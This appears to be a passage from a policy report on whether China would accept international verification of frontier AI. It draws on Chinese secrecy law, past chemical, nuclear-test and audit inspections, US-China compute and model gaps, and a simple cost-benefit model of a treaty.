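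The 2010 text of the State Secrets Law, in China Daily's *Law of the People's Republic of China on Guarding State Secrets*, defines state secrets as matters bearing on national security and interests that are classified under statutory procedures and restricted to a limited group for a set period. It requires every enterprise and citizen to guard them. WilmerHale's *China Revised the State Secrets Law* (2024) explains that the 2024 revision kept the broad definition, which covers areas from defence to finance and infrastructure, and that its vagueness leaves the government discretion over enforcement. A data centre manager therefore could not safely assume that the law allows disclosure of how many chips the building holds.

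The same discretion would let the government clear specified information for inspectors. If that required changing the law, the legislature could act quickly. Its Standing Committee passed the 2024 revision after two readings, although most laws have three.

The Data Security Law of 2021 is the law most directly connected to sovereignty. Article 1 lists preserving sovereignty among its purposes, according to the translation in SESEC's *Data Security Law of the People's Republic of China* (2021). Article 36 bars organisations and individuals from giving data stored in China to foreign judicial or law enforcement bodies without official approval. By contrast, Article 35 requires them to cooperate when China's own security agencies lawfully request data, according to China Daily's *Data Security Law of the People's Republic of China* (2021).

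Article 36 also allows for cooperation, since Chinese authorities are to handle foreign requests under treaties and agreements that China has joined, or on the basis of equality and reciprocity, according to China Justice Observer. Lawyers' accounts differ on whether a treaty removes the need for approval. Han Kun, a Chinese law firm, reads the law as requiring approval where no treaty, intergovernmental agreement or reciprocal arrangement applies. Chambers' *Data Protection and Privacy 2025* (2025) states the requirement without that exception. A carefully drafted treaty would avoid the dispute by including the approval in its text.

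An AI inspectorate might not count as a judicial or law enforcement body, in which case Article 36 would not apply. The law's export controls on data related to national security or international obligations still could. Washington could not safely bypass Beijing by writing inspection rights into US law. Chambers notes that China's commerce ministry has separate rules to counter what it considers unjustified application of foreign law outside the country that made it.

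The **Anti-Espionage Law** is the most frightening of the three for individuals. It covers stealing state secrets or providing them illegally to foreigners, and a 2023 revision extended this to other documents and data related to national security. Disclosure that a treaty authorised should not be illegal, but an engineer who answered one question too many might not want to rely on that. The officials escorting inspectors would have worries of their own. Civil servants must also protect "work secrets", meaning internal information below the level of a state secret, and the 2023 revision added clauses on these for the security agencies' staff, according to Geopolitechs' *Will China's revised State Secrets Law add risks for foreign businesses?*

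Beijing could agree to verification despite these laws, but together they make it very hard for a Chinese developer to volunteer for it. Foreign inspectors would first need the government's permission, the people they questioned would need written protection, and whistleblowers would need the widest exemption.

### A Chinese test with a signed result

Suppose Beijing and Washington agree on a test of whether a model could help an amateur make a biological weapon. A Chinese state laboratory runs the test on a new Chinese model, digitally signs the result and sends it to Washington. No foreigner enters the building or gets access to the model.

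This arrangement respects consent if China agreed to it. It also respects immunity if immunity only means keeping foreigners away from Chinese facilities. But if immunity means that China should never have to answer to outsiders for what happens inside its borders, even a one-line result is a concession, because Washington will judge it and may demand action. Beijing already accepted a little of this accountability when it agreed to the incident channel.

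China's secrecy laws would still matter, since the authorities might classify a finding that a Chinese model was dangerous. If they cleared each result separately, they could release the favorable ones and withhold the rest. A fixed timetable for releasing results would help, because Washington would then notice if one was missing.

In this arrangement, a digital signature shows who issued the result and that nobody altered it afterwards, but it cannot show that the laboratory tested the right model or reported honestly. Chinese regulators can lack the independence and incentives to enforce even national law consistently, according to *Local detours on a narrow path*. Without some further check, Washington would still have to take Beijing's word for the result. The mutual recognition of safety assessments proposed in the 2025 action plan would not fix this if each side simply accepted the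 other's results.

Foreign observers in the laboratory would provide the missing evidence, but the arrangement was designed to avoid a foreign presence. Chinese models with public weights offer a partial solution, because American testers could run the same test on their own copies and compare the results. If the results repeatedly matched, the testers would have some reason to trust the laboratory, but no proof that it would be as honest about a model only it could test.

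## Foreign inspections that China has accepted

China receives foreign inspectors about twice a month under the Chemical Weapons Convention. But the places and records it has opened to inspection are mostly well away from its military secrets: chemical plants, civilian nuclear sites and the files of accounting firms. Inspections under the 1996 nuclear test ban would come much closer to those secrets. China signed that treaty after long bargaining over inspections, but none has ever taken place under it.

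### Chemical plants and abandoned weapons

The Chemical Weapons Convention, which took effect in April 1997, requires members to declare plants that handle certain chemicals. Inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) visit some of them to check the declarations. China had received 710 on-site inspections by March 2025, according to its foreign ministry's *The Chemical Weapons Convention* (2025). The government said in a white paper on arms control that November, carried by China Daily, that China had more declared industrial facilities and had received more OPCW inspections than any other member. This is plausible, since China has the world's largest chemical industry.

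China needs a bureaucracy to host so many visits. An office in the industry ministry handles daily work, a joint body of several ministries settles larger questions, and provinces and some cities and counties have their own offices. The industry ministry, which took part in the 2024 AI talks, therefore has long experience receiving foreign inspectors.

The convention also allows "challenge" inspections. A member that suspects a violation can demand a short-notice visit, even to an undeclared site. *Unfinished Business* (Johnson, 2009), a history of the test-ban negotiations, describes how the United States proposed such visits "anytime, anywhere" in 1984 and then retreated after the Soviet Union accepted the idea. American defence and intelligence agencies had their own secrets to protect. China, India, Iran and Pakistan gave guarded approval to a weaker American proposal in 1991. The final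 text kept short-notice inspections but added "managed access", which lets the host shield secrets unrelated to the treaty as long as inspectors see enough to judge compliance.

The foreign ministry's account does not mention any challenge inspection in China. The 710 visits therefore show that Beijing tolerates routine checks of sites it has declared, but not that it would accept a search for undeclared ones.

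China also benefits from OPCW inspections. Japanese forces buried or abandoned chemical weapons in China at the end of the Second World War, and these have since turned up in more than 120 locations, according to China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs. The convention obliges Japan to destroy them, and the OPCW checks its progress. In July 2025, China (2025) told the OPCW that it had received more than 500 industry inspections. That leaves up to about 200 inspections of other kinds, many of them presumably connected with the Japanese weapons. In March 2026, China (2026) asked the OPCW to strengthen its monitoring and verification of the destruction. Beijing can therefore want more inspection on its own territory, at least when another country is accountable for the results.

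### Civilian nuclear sites

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) uses safeguards, which consist of inspections and material accounting, to check that nuclear material is not used in weapons. In a country that has promised not to build nuclear weapons, safeguards cover all nuclear material, and a missing quantity may reveal a secret weapons programme. China has made no such promise because the Non-Proliferation Treaty recognises it as one of five nuclear-weapon states. Inspectors at a Chinese power station can confirm that the fuel there remains in civilian use, but this does not limit China's arsenal because China may lawfully make weapons material elsewhere.

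The five recognised nuclear-weapon states accept safeguards by voluntary offer. Each proposes some civilian facilities, and the IAEA selects from them. The United States made its offer to show countries without nuclear weapons that safeguards brought no economic disadvantage, according to the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission. China was the last of the five to make an offer. In 1985 its delegate surprised an IAEA conference by promising to open "some of its civilian nuclear installations" at "an appropriate time", but did not name any, according to the Los Angeles Times' *China, in Surprise Move, to Open Some Atomic Plants for Inspection*. The IAEA says the resulting agreement entered into force on 18 September 1989.

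China faced little visible pressure, apart from the awkwardness of being last, and it gained a practical benefit. Sha Zukang, who later led China's test-ban negotiations, recalled in Heilmann's *Oral History Interview with Sha Zukang* (2016) that Beijing had first seen the IAEA as a "watchdog" for the developed countries. Beijing came to view the agency more favourably as it helped China's new nuclear industry meet technical standards.

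China signed an Additional Protocol in 1998, and in 2002 it became the first nuclear-weapon state to complete the domestic procedures for bringing one into force, according to *International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) Safeguards* (2010), published by China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs. China's commitments under the protocol are modest. It undertook to report its nuclear cooperation with countries without nuclear weapons, as the Nautilus Institute notes. The American, British and French protocols also allow "complementary access", meaning visits beyond the normal safeguards routine, but the Chinese and Russian protocols do not, according to the disarmament website Hiroshima for Peace.

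The agreements also allow nuclear-weapon states to withdraw material from safeguards. Hiroshima for Peace quotes an IAEA statement that no material was withdrawn from the selected facilities in the other four countries. That sentence does not mention China, which may have withdrawn material. A similar arrangement for AI would let a government choose which data centres to show inspectors and withdraw anything it later wanted to keep private.

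### Bargaining over test-ban inspections

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, negotiated between 1994 and 1996, bans all nuclear explosions. Its network of 321 monitoring stations detects tremors and sound waves and samples the air for radioactive material. Members can request an on-site inspection if an event looks suspicious. The treaty directly affected China's nuclear arsenal. China had conducted 45 tests, compared with more than 1,000 by the United States, and *The Return of Nuclear Testing* (Alam and Singh, 2026) states that China would probably need more tests to develop significantly different or lighter warheads.

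The negotiators disagreed over what evidence could justify an inspection. The American delegation wanted to allow any information, including from its satellites and intelligence services. China wanted to exclude all national technical means, which it called "inherently selective, arbitrary and subjective", and said that it had already suffered from false American intelligence. According to Johnson, the Chinese delegation did not object to satellites themselves. It proposed a set of internationally funded satellites, which most delegations considered far too expensive.

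China lost most of this argument. The treaty permits evidence from national technical means as long as it is consistent with international law, a phrase that the negotiators understood to exclude espionage. The dispute would probably return in any AI talks, because finding undeclared data centres depends heavily on satellites and intelligence. China now has many satellites, which weakens the complaint that only a few privileged states can collect such evidence. But it would still have reason to fear an inspection based on a false American accusation.

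China did better on the vote needed to launch an inspection. The United States wanted a quick and simple decision. China wanted to require approval from two-thirds of the treaty's 51-member Executive Council, or 34 votes, while the chair of the talks proposed a simple majority, or 26. Sha called the issue "make or break" and said that China could not sign unless the text changed. He settled for 30 votes, halfway between the two proposals. According to Johnson, this was the only substantive amendment to the chair's final draft, and Washington gave way partly because it did not want China to walk out as India had.

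Even with this amendment, China accepted a great deal on paper. Once the treaty is in force, 30 governments could send inspectors to Lop Nur, the Chinese test site, against Beijing's wishes. The inspectors would have to arrive within a week of the request and could stay for 60 days, or up to 130 with an extension. Managed access would protect sensitive facilities unrelated to testing. MIRI's draft AI treaty, though severe, would let Beijing block an inspection of a suspected site.

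Russia asked for extra monitoring near the main test sites, and China objected that Lop Nur was already watched more closely than most places. The Americans got around this objection by arranging for a station in Kazakhstan to move nearer the Chinese border, which did not require Beijing's explicit agreement.

China signed the treaty on 24 September 1996 and says it has not tested a nuclear weapon since that July, but it has never ratified the treaty. The treaty cannot take effect until 44 named states, including China and the United States, ratify it. After the US Senate rejected the treaty in 1999, Sha said Chinese ratification was "only a matter of time", according to The Independent. In *US can untie the nuclear knot*, Sha (2014) put the responsibility on Washington. Beijing still wants the United States to ratify first.

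Construction of the monitoring network has gone ahead without ratification, though slowly. Alam and Singh list eleven stations and a laboratory in China. The treaty organisation has certified six of the stations, the first in 2016, two decades after China signed. Another four are ready but uncertified, one is under construction, and the laboratory is only planned.

The unratified treaty does not yet allow inspectors to investigate a suspected nuclear test. On 6 February 2026, a senior American official alleged that China had carried out a nuclear test on 22 June 2020 and hidden it by "decoupling", which means exploding the device in a large underground cavity to muffle the tremor. China denied it. The head of the treaty organisation said that its monitoring network had detected nothing consistent with a nuclear test explosion that day. This counts against the allegation but does not settle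 it, because the network's designers worked from a baseline of one kiloton and a small, muffled explosion might escape notice. Inspectors could still look for an underground cavity or residual radioactivity, but only if the treaty takes effect.

### Why China signed

China gave up tests that its weapons scientists wanted, without obvious compensation. *Social States* (Johnston 2007), a study of China in international institutions, explains such choices partly by social pressure. Governments care how a group regards them. Praise, which Johnston calls "back-patting", raises a country's standing, while open disapproval makes isolation uncomfortable. A government may therefore accept a limit on its power even without a material reward or a threat of punishment.

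China's military scientists had deep reservations about the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, according to Gill and Medeiros's 2000 article, *Foreign and Domestic Influences on China's Arms Control and Nonproliferation Policies*. But after France's last test in January 1996, China was the only country still testing, and most developing countries, whose good opinion Beijing valued, supported a ban. When China announced its moratorium that July, it described the decision as partly a response to an appeal from states without nuclear weapons.

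Sha told Heilmann a similar story about the Non-Proliferation Treaty in their interview. In 1995, he says, Beijing decided at the last minute to support extending the treaty for only 25 years, and he persuaded it to accept an indefinite extension. One of his main arguments was that many developing countries were sponsoring the indefinite version, so opposing them would be "politically wrong". Sha was describing his own success two decades later, so his account should be treated with some caution. Even so, it is revealing that he remembered this as an argument that worked on his superiors.

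The rival explanation is that China did face material costs. Japan suspended grant aid after a Chinese test in May 1995, and some analysts thought China cancelled another test that autumn to avoid losing more. After China signed, the two countries began negotiating loans worth about $5.3 billion. Sha also wrote, in an article reprinted by The BRICS Post, that Washington had "exerted great pressure upon China". The treaty also had some security benefits, since it would stop the other nuclear powers from testing.

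Money alone is a poor explanation, because Japan left its much larger soft loans untouched even after China's final test. Johnston's account also helps explain why China then signed the treaty without ratifying it. Signing was enough to end its isolation, and ratifying would have brought Chinese territory closer to compulsory inspection. After the US Senate rejected the treaty, few governments could single China out for waiting.

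### Audit files in Hong Kong

The clearest case of China accepting inspections under threat comes from finance. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) inspects the accounting firms that audit companies listed in the United States, including firms abroad. It works in more than 50 jurisdictions, but for years Chinese authorities denied it full access in mainland China and Hong Kong. In 2020, Congress passed a law to ban trading in a company's shares if the board could not fully inspect its auditor for three consecutive years. In 2021, the board formally found that China was obstructing its inspections, which started the three-year count.

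On 26 August 2022, China's securities regulator and finance ministry signed an agreement with the US Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB). The board's chair, Erica Williams, promised access with "no loopholes and no exceptions", according to Compliance Week's *‘A step in the process’*. More than 30 American staff then spent nine weeks in Hong Kong, from September to November. They inspected KPMG Huazhen, a mainland firm, and PricewaterhouseCoopers in Hong Kong, and examined eight audits. According to the PCAOB (2022), its staff chose what to inspect without input from Chinese officials, and selected from the kinds of audit that China had previously withheld, including those of large state-owned enterprises and companies in sensitive industries.

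The inspectors read complete, unredacted files. Chinese authorities handed over, in two batches, the copies that the inspectors asked to keep, and the securities regulator arranged for witnesses to appear. Beijing therefore gave up control over the contents of the files but kept a role in delivering them to the Americans. The fieldwork for a mainland firm also took place outside the mainland. This account comes from the board, which had an interest in presenting the new access as complete but could also restart the count towards a trading ban if China held anything back.

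On 15 December 2022, the board withdrew its earlier finding. The arrangement has survived, but the board must reassess its access every year, and American doubts have returned. In February 2026, Paul Atkins, chair of the Securities and Exchange Commission, told senators that new board members would examine whether its access was "robust" (*Chinese Auditor Oversight Set for Renewed Scrutiny Under Atkins*, Bloomberg Tax, 2026). Roland (2026), in *US SEC's Atkins says PCAOB members to review China compliance*, describes a suspicion that China may be gaming the agreement. Atkins did not present findings against China.

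### What the cases have in common

| Feature | Chemical weapons | Nuclear safeguards | Test ban | Audits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal treatment | Same rules for all members | Lighter rules for the five nuclear-weapon states | Same rules for all members | Terms set by an American law |
| Multilateral form | Yes | Yes, through the IAEA | Yes | No |
| Managed access | Host may shield unrelated secrets | China chooses which sites to offer | Host may shield unrelated secrets | Complete files, but read in Hong Kong |
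| Outside pressure | Little visible, and a benefit from Japan's duties | Mild | Broad disapproval and some lost aid | Threat of a trading ban |
| Distance from core military capability | Mostly far | Far | Near | Far |

Inspectors who have come to China have worked at some distance from its core military capability, and in every case China has had some influence over which places they entered or how they worked. The test ban is consistent with this pattern, since it came closer to the nuclear arsenal than the other agreements and no inspector has come to China under it.

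Equal treatment and multilateral form are less consistent features of the inspections China has accepted. Beijing praises both. In November 2025, the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *China's Position Paper on Upholding Multilateralism, Solidarity and Cooperation at the OPCW* (2025) called the OPCW an integral part of the "U.N.-centered international system". But China accepted unequal nuclear safeguards that favoured it, and it opened audit files to a single foreign regulator when Chinese companies might otherwise have lost their American listings. Neither feature can be strictly necessary, although either might make an agreement easier to defend at home.

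These four cases cannot show which features led Beijing to accept inspections, because proposals it refused might have had the same features. China's refusal to join nuclear arms talks with the United States and Russia suggests that it matters how close an inspection comes to military activities, but that proposal differed from the four accepted ones in many other ways.

Frontier AI is also hard to place in the table. A commercial data centre resembles a chemical plant in that a company owns it and most of its work is civilian, but its contents are much easier to steal. An inspector can confirm that a plant makes pesticide without taking away much of value, but one who can copy a model's weights could take the whole product. Managed access would therefore have to be stricter than at a chemical plant, perhaps letting inspectors count the chips but not access the network that connects them.

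Under a different design, modelled on the audit accord, Chinese developers could bring records of large training runs to Hong Kong, where foreign specialists would choose which ones to read and would question the engineers responsible. No foreigner would need to enter a mainland data centre. But the specialists could not tell from the records alone whether a company had left out a run or invented the figures. Auditors can check a company's accounts against records from its banks and customers, and AI inspectors would need similar outside evidence, such as electricity bills or chip sales.

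Delay could be another obstacle. The audit board completed its first inspections within four months of the accord, but it already had trained staff and methods in use around the world, and AI has no such inspectorate. China took four years to turn its 1985 nuclear offer into a working agreement, and the test-ban stations took far longer.

Beijing also does not yet face much of the kinds of pressure that moved it before. In 1996, China was almost alone in opposing a nuclear test ban that most of the world wanted. In 2022, it could remove the threat that its companies would be delisted from American stock exchanges by opening their audit files to American inspectors. No large group of countries is now demanding access to Chinese AI developers, and Washington has not offered to admit Chinese inspectors to American developers.

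## How the gap with the United States affects China's interest in verification

China trails the United States in frontier AI, with its leading developers months behind in models and years behind in chips. Some observers conclude that Beijing would refuse verification because it needs to catch up and has weaknesses to hide. Others think it should want verification because checks could restrain a stronger rival. Both groups tend to discuss a single capability gap rather than separate gaps in models and chips.

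### Months in models, years in chips

On 3 December 2026, the best model with published weights was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) calculated that it was 93 days behind the best closed models on public sale. It scored 337 on an index for comparing models over time, a level Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached about three months earlier. Claude Fable 5.2 led with 368. The lag was 64 days when Moonshot published Kimi's weights on 4 November, and it grows by a day every day until a better open model appears.

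Other measures give a somewhat longer lag. On the research group Epoch AI's general index, open-weight models have lagged by an average of four months since January 2026. In cybersecurity, Barry compared the Chinese model GLM-5.3 with closed models in October and found a gap of six to seven months (*Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*). *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from Britain's AI Security Institute, had reported a gap of four to seven months for two earlier Chinese models, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. All these figures compare publicly available models, and Raschka warns that laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier in private.

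The compute gap is far wider. Huawei's campus at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, is one of China's largest AI data centres. In *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (2026) estimate that it has about 81,000 H100-equivalents in operation, roughly 7% of the capacity of Colossus 2, a SpaceX site in Tennessee. They expect Horinger to stay far behind until at least 2028.

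Comparing individual sites could mislead, but the national figures show a similar gap. China has about 18% of the world's AI chips but only 10% of its AI compute, because its chips are weaker, according to Epoch AI estimates reported in *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* (何, 2026). The United States accounted for 78% of the compute that came into use in the first half of 2026. Dan Wang's essay in Freedom Frequency's *America and China* puts the American advantage at about seven to one.

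The gap is not about to close, either. Somala and Bye (2026), in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, expect Huawei to make a quarter as many AI chips as Nvidia in 2026. Huawei's newest chip has about a seventh of the computing power of Nvidia's B300, so its total output of compute will be roughly 1/25 of Nvidia's. They think Huawei will remain about four years behind until 2030.

Chinese developers stay within months of the frontier on so little hardware partly through good engineering. The commentator Parekh (2026), in *AI*, names three American sources of help: Nvidia chips smuggled into China, Nvidia chips rented in data centres abroad, and the outputs of American models, which Chinese companies use to train their own. An inspector might come across evidence of any of these.

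### A limit that freezes the ranking

The simplest argument for refusal is that a verified limit, enforced by foreign inspectors, would make the American lead permanent.

Whether this is true depends on the kind of limit. If both countries stopped adding chips, China would remain at about a seventh of America's compute. But a very low common ceiling on the size of training runs, like the one in MIRI's draft treaty, would stop developers in both countries at the same point. A ceiling near the current American level would let Chinese developers reach it while the Americans waited. The United States would still have an advantage, because a country with more chips can run more copies of an equally good model.

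China once accepted a limit that preserved its disadvantage, signing the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty after conducting far fewer tests than the United States. But it has never ratified the treaty, so the precedent is better evidence that Beijing would sign an AI agreement than that it would accept verification.

A country also has more reason to avoid a freeze now if it expects to be stronger later. China is building power stations very quickly, and *In the AI race with the US, this is the one advantage* (Yew and Wen, 2026) describes electricity as something that could help it narrow the gap. China is already closer to the United States in total data-centre capacity than in AI compute. *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom* (Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi, 2026) counts more than 24 gigawatts of data-centre capacity in China and 56 in the United States.

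However, China appears to be short of chips rather than electricity. It has buildings and power for more chips than it can make or buy. Somala and Bye do not expect China to have its own versions of the most advanced chipmaking machines until after 2030. If China's leaders believed this forecast, they would see less to gain from waiting. They might still wait, since governments are often more optimistic about their own industries than outside analysts are.

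### What inspectors might find

Verification would also reveal things that Beijing has reasons to hide even if it kept every rule. In *The China syndrome threatens America’s AI lead even with chip controls*, a commentary written with colleagues at Yale, Pensalwar (2026) puts the value of restricted Nvidia chips that reached Chinese businesses and the Chinese military at $10 billion. The serial numbers in a chip register like the one in MIRI's draft could help American investigators work out which distributor sold a chip and who passed it on. Beijing would see a complete register as an admission that China had obtained restricted chips, and the register would probably lead to the smuggling routes being shut down.

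Rented chips are harder to discover this way because they are outside China, and they are a large part of what Chinese developers use. *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (ServerNews, 2026), a Russian report citing the South China Morning Post, puts the foreign cloud capacity available to China in 2026 at about one million H100-equivalents, about twelve times the capacity of the Horinger campus, and projects 2.8 million by the end of 2027. Inspectors would learn about its use only if they could read the developers' records of training runs. They might also learn from those records whether a company had trained its model on the outputs of an American model.

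Inspections would also expose technical weaknesses. Inspectors who spent a month in a data centre full of Huawei chips would see how often the chips failed and how much of their nominal speed the software could use. Nvidia would want this information, as would the US officials who decide which exports to restrict next.

Part of this damage has already happened. In November 2026, Washington and the American laboratories moved against all three sources Parekh lists, without help from inspectors. If the new restrictions work, Beijing will have fewer active routes to protect, although the smuggled chips will still be in its data centers. A treaty could also help by promising that nobody would use inspection data to enforce export controls. Beijing would have good reason to doubt that promise, because an American official who learned of a smuggling network would find it hard to disregard the information.

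### Ambiguity and the nuclear precedent

Ambiguity can protect a weaker country even when it has broken no rule. In nuclear strategy, for example, a country with a small arsenal deters an attack only if some of its weapons would survive a first strike. An attacker who does not know how many weapons there are, or where they are, cannot be sure of destroying them all.

China has long followed this logic. It publishes its nuclear doctrine, including a promise never to use nuclear weapons first, but not the number of warheads it has. Chinese officials have argued that openness about intentions matters more than openness about numbers, and that the countries with the largest arsenals should go first. China has hundreds of warheads, while the United States and Russia each have thousands.

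Trump has sought a treaty with China and Russia to reduce nuclear arsenals since his first term, but China has consistently rejected it on the grounds that its own arsenal is much smaller, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026).

That position survived the three leaders' meeting in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026. Their declaration promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks and preventing proliferation, but set no date and did not mention negotiations on reductions. Putin said afterwards that nobody would be forced to comply with it. Xi went further in one respect, saying that nuclear weapons should be "completely prohibited and thoroughly destroyed over time" (Xiong, 2026, *Xi chairs groundbreaking China-Russia-U.S. summit with Putin, Trump*). His statement is compatible with China's earlier position because abolition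 would leave all three countries with no nuclear weapons, whereas a partial reduction would require China to reveal how many it has and might leave it with fewer than the other two. Supporting abolition also carries little risk for China while nobody is offering it.

If Beijing reasoned about AI in the same way, it would discuss risks and set up crisis channels, but refuse to let its chips be counted until its total was closer to that of the United States. So far it has agreed to an incident channel but not to declare its chips, which fits this reasoning. This is only weak evidence that Beijing thinks this way, because the United States has not declared its chips either, and there is no sign that either government has asked the other to.

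The analogy is also weak in places. A hidden missile deters because an enemy fears it might exist, but a hidden data centre deters only if the enemy believes it contains something formidable. Chinese developers seem to see more benefit in showing their capabilities than in hiding them, since they publish the weights of their best models. Ambiguity might protect China by concealing the location of its data centres, which an enemy could bomb, and its total compute, which Washington could use to judge how well export controls are working.

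Outsiders can already remove some of that ambiguity. Cottier and Bye estimated Horinger's power from the cooling equipment on its roofs, and concluded from coloured "ghosts" in one satellite image that the fans were turning. But their estimate for the site still ranges from 36,000 to 141,000 H100-equivalents. Everlyn and colleagues note that published estimates of China's total data-centre capacity differ by a factor of 15. Washington would therefore still learn a good deal from an honest declaration.

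### Why the weaker side might want checks

A common limit on AI capability would bind the leader first and burden it more than the follower. If both countries agreed to train nothing better than today's best American model, American developers would have to stop at once, while Chinese developers could continue for several months before reaching the limit. American companies would also have spent far more on chips that they could no longer use as planned.

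This makes a deal more attractive to Beijing but less attractive to Washington, which would also have to sign it. American negotiators would presumably prefer a limit that preserved their lead, such as a freeze on new chips. So the two governments could agree that frontier AI needed a verified limit and still disagree about what that limit should be.

Verification may also be valuable to China apart from the limit it enforces. Americans can download China's best open models and examine them in detail. Chinese researchers cannot do the same with the leading American models, and they cannot examine an unreleased one at all. If an American laboratory found a way to make AI systems do most of its research, and its lead grew from three months to three years before it released anything, Beijing might learn of this too late to respond. Inspectors with access to large American training runs could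 give Beijing some warning, but Washington would have to accept equal access, which it has not offered.

China already has satellites, spies and many scientists who read American papers, so some supporters of this argument overstate it when they call verification the trailing side's only assurance against a sudden breakthrough. These sources are imperfect substitutes for inspectors, but inspectors could also miss a breakthrough. A better algorithm might need no more chips than the treaty allows, and inspectors might not interview the engineer who invented it.

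A warning alone would not be enough for China, either. If inspectors reported that an American laboratory was about to pull far ahead, China would need a rule that stopped the laboratory or some way to respond in time, and with a seventh of the United States' compute, it might have neither.

### A small model of the choice

A simple calculation shows how these arguments pull against one another. It is an illustration with invented numbers, not an estimate.

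Let *w* be the share of the gains from advanced AI that China expects without a deal, *d* the gains from catching up that it would give up under a deal, and *e* the harm to China from exposing its secrets to inspectors. Let *c* be the chance that an unrestrained race ends in catastrophe, and *L* the loss to China if it does. *w*, *d*, *e* and *L* are measured on a scale where 1 is the total gain available to everyone.

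Without a deal, China gets *w* if the race ends safely and loses *L* if it does not, so its expected result is (1 − *c*)*w* − *cL*. Suppose that a deal removes the danger completely. China then gets *w* − *d* − *e*. The deal is better for China when

*w* − *d* − *e* > (1 − *c*)*w* − *cL*

which simplifies to

*e* + *d* < *c*(*w* + *L*).

The left side is what China gives up under the deal. The right side is the expected loss the deal prevents, which is the chance of a catastrophe multiplied by the sum of the share China would lose in one and the damage itself.

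Take *w* = 0.25, *L* = 1 and a combined cost *e* + *d* of 0.1:

| | Danger of 20% (*c* = 0.2) | Danger of 2% (*c* = 0.02) |
|---|---|---|
| China's result without a deal | 0 | 0.225 |
| China's result with a deal | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| Highest cost worth paying, *c*(*w* + *L*) | 0.25 | 0.025 |
| Decision | Accept | Refuse |

With these numbers, Beijing changes its decision when it puts the risk of loss of control at 8%. Two Chinese leaders could therefore agree about the capability gap, espionage and chip smuggling but disagree about the treaty because one thinks loss of control is more likely.

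The size of the gap has little direct effect on China's decision. If China fell further behind and its expected share dropped from 0.25 to 0.1, the largest loss worth accepting at a danger of 20% would fall only from 0.25 to 0.22. Being behind matters mainly because of the catching-up that China would give up and the secrets it would expose, both of which depend on the terms of the deal. Under a common ceiling near the American level, *d* might be close to zero or even negative, since China would catch up faster than in a race.

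### What the model leaves out

No real agreement would remove all the danger. If a deal reduces the chance of catastrophe from *c* to *c*′, the condition becomes *e* + *d* < (*c* − *c*′)(*w* + *L*). With the same numbers, the deal has to cut the danger by at least eight percentage points, for instance from 20% to 12%. Weak verification could fail this test even if Beijing were very frightened of a catastrophe, because a deal that is easy to cheat on may expose secrets without making anyone much safer.

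The model also includes only China's own outcome. Leaders who see AI as a contest for power may care more about how China does relative to the United States, and might refuse a deal that helped China but helped the United States more. They might also accept some losses if the United States lost more, which is another reason a common ceiling could appeal to them.

Treating Beijing as one person with one estimate of *c* is another simplification. The state security ministry would probably worry most about exposure, the industry ministry about catching up, and the scientists who advise the leadership about catastrophe. Nobody can measure *c*, and the leaders have no agreed way to calculate it, though a serious incident could raise their estimate overnight.

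Perhaps the most serious omission is that Beijing has alternatives to a verification deal. It could tighten its own controls and hope that Washington did the same, which would avoid exposing Chinese laboratories to inspection but leave the danger from American AI in place. It could also wait, because if American regulators or voters slowed the leading laboratories, China would get part of the benefit of a deal without accepting verification.

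### Chip exports as a bargaining item

In the model, Washington could offset China's costs by easing its export controls. A concession worth *x* to China reduces the cost of the deal to *e* + *d* − *x*. If Beijing puts the danger at 20%, it accepts the deal without a concession. At 2%, the concession would have to be worth more than 0.075, which is three times what the reduction in danger is worth to Beijing. The lower Beijing's estimate of the danger, the more of the deal's value to China comes from access to chips rather than from safety.

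The United States could offer China advanced chips in return for accepting verification. The gap between Huawei and Nvidia shows how much these chips could add to China's supply, and Washington has already bargained over them. From October 2022, companies needed a licence to ship the most advanced chips to China, and the default was to refuse one. In December 2025, Trump let Nvidia sell its H200 chips to approved Chinese buyers, and the government negotiated a 25% share of the revenue. Since it relaxed a national security rule for money, it might also do so for verification.

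Recent US policy has gone the other way. Pensalwar describes a November 2026 Commerce Department rule to restrict Chinese access to rented American chips, and a bill, backed by the Speaker of the House, to tighten controls on hardware exports. In CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026), analysts warn that the new curbs could test the détente between the two countries. George Chen, a consultant Ng interviewed in Shenzhen, thought farm trade was a much easier subject than AI and chips. The current trade truce lasts only until 10 January 2027, which leaves little time to add something as complicated as AI and chips to it.

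It would also matter whether Washington sold finished chips or the machines that make them. Finished chips would help Chinese developers soon, but Washington could stop deliveries if relations worsened, and Beijing might not want to weaken Huawei by depending on Nvidia again. Chipmaking machines would be worth more over time because they would let China supply itself. Washington would be very reluctant to sell them for that reason, and because it could not take back the knowledge China had gained if China later expelled the inspectors.

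More chips could also add to the danger the deal is supposed to reduce. One way to limit this would be to sell them only to declared data centres that accept monitoring, and to deliver them in stages as inspectors confirm where the earlier chips went. Inspecting legally purchased chips would not expose smuggling routes, so this would lower *e* as well as raise *x*. But the monitoring would not cover chips already in China, and Chinese developers could put the monitored chips to approved uses while training other models on the unmonitored ones.

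## Military-civil fusion and the inspection of AI facilities

China has so far kept most foreign inspectors away from its armed forces. An AI agreement could also keep inspectors away from them if civilian data centres were clearly separate from military ones. Military-civil fusion, China's policy of sharing technology, staff and facilities between civilian and defence work, aims to remove that separation.

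### The policy and its disappearance from public view

Chinese leaders have wanted civilian industry to help the armed forces since Deng Xiaoping's time. Xi Jinping made this a national strategy in 2015, and in 2017 the Party set up a central commission to run it, with Xi as director. Every province then created its own commission. In *Myths and Realities of China's Military-Civil Fusion Strategy* (2021), the Center for a New American Security, an American think tank, counted more than 35 investment funds for military-civil fusion. The funds announced a total of over $68.5 billion, though some may not have raised or spent what they claimed.

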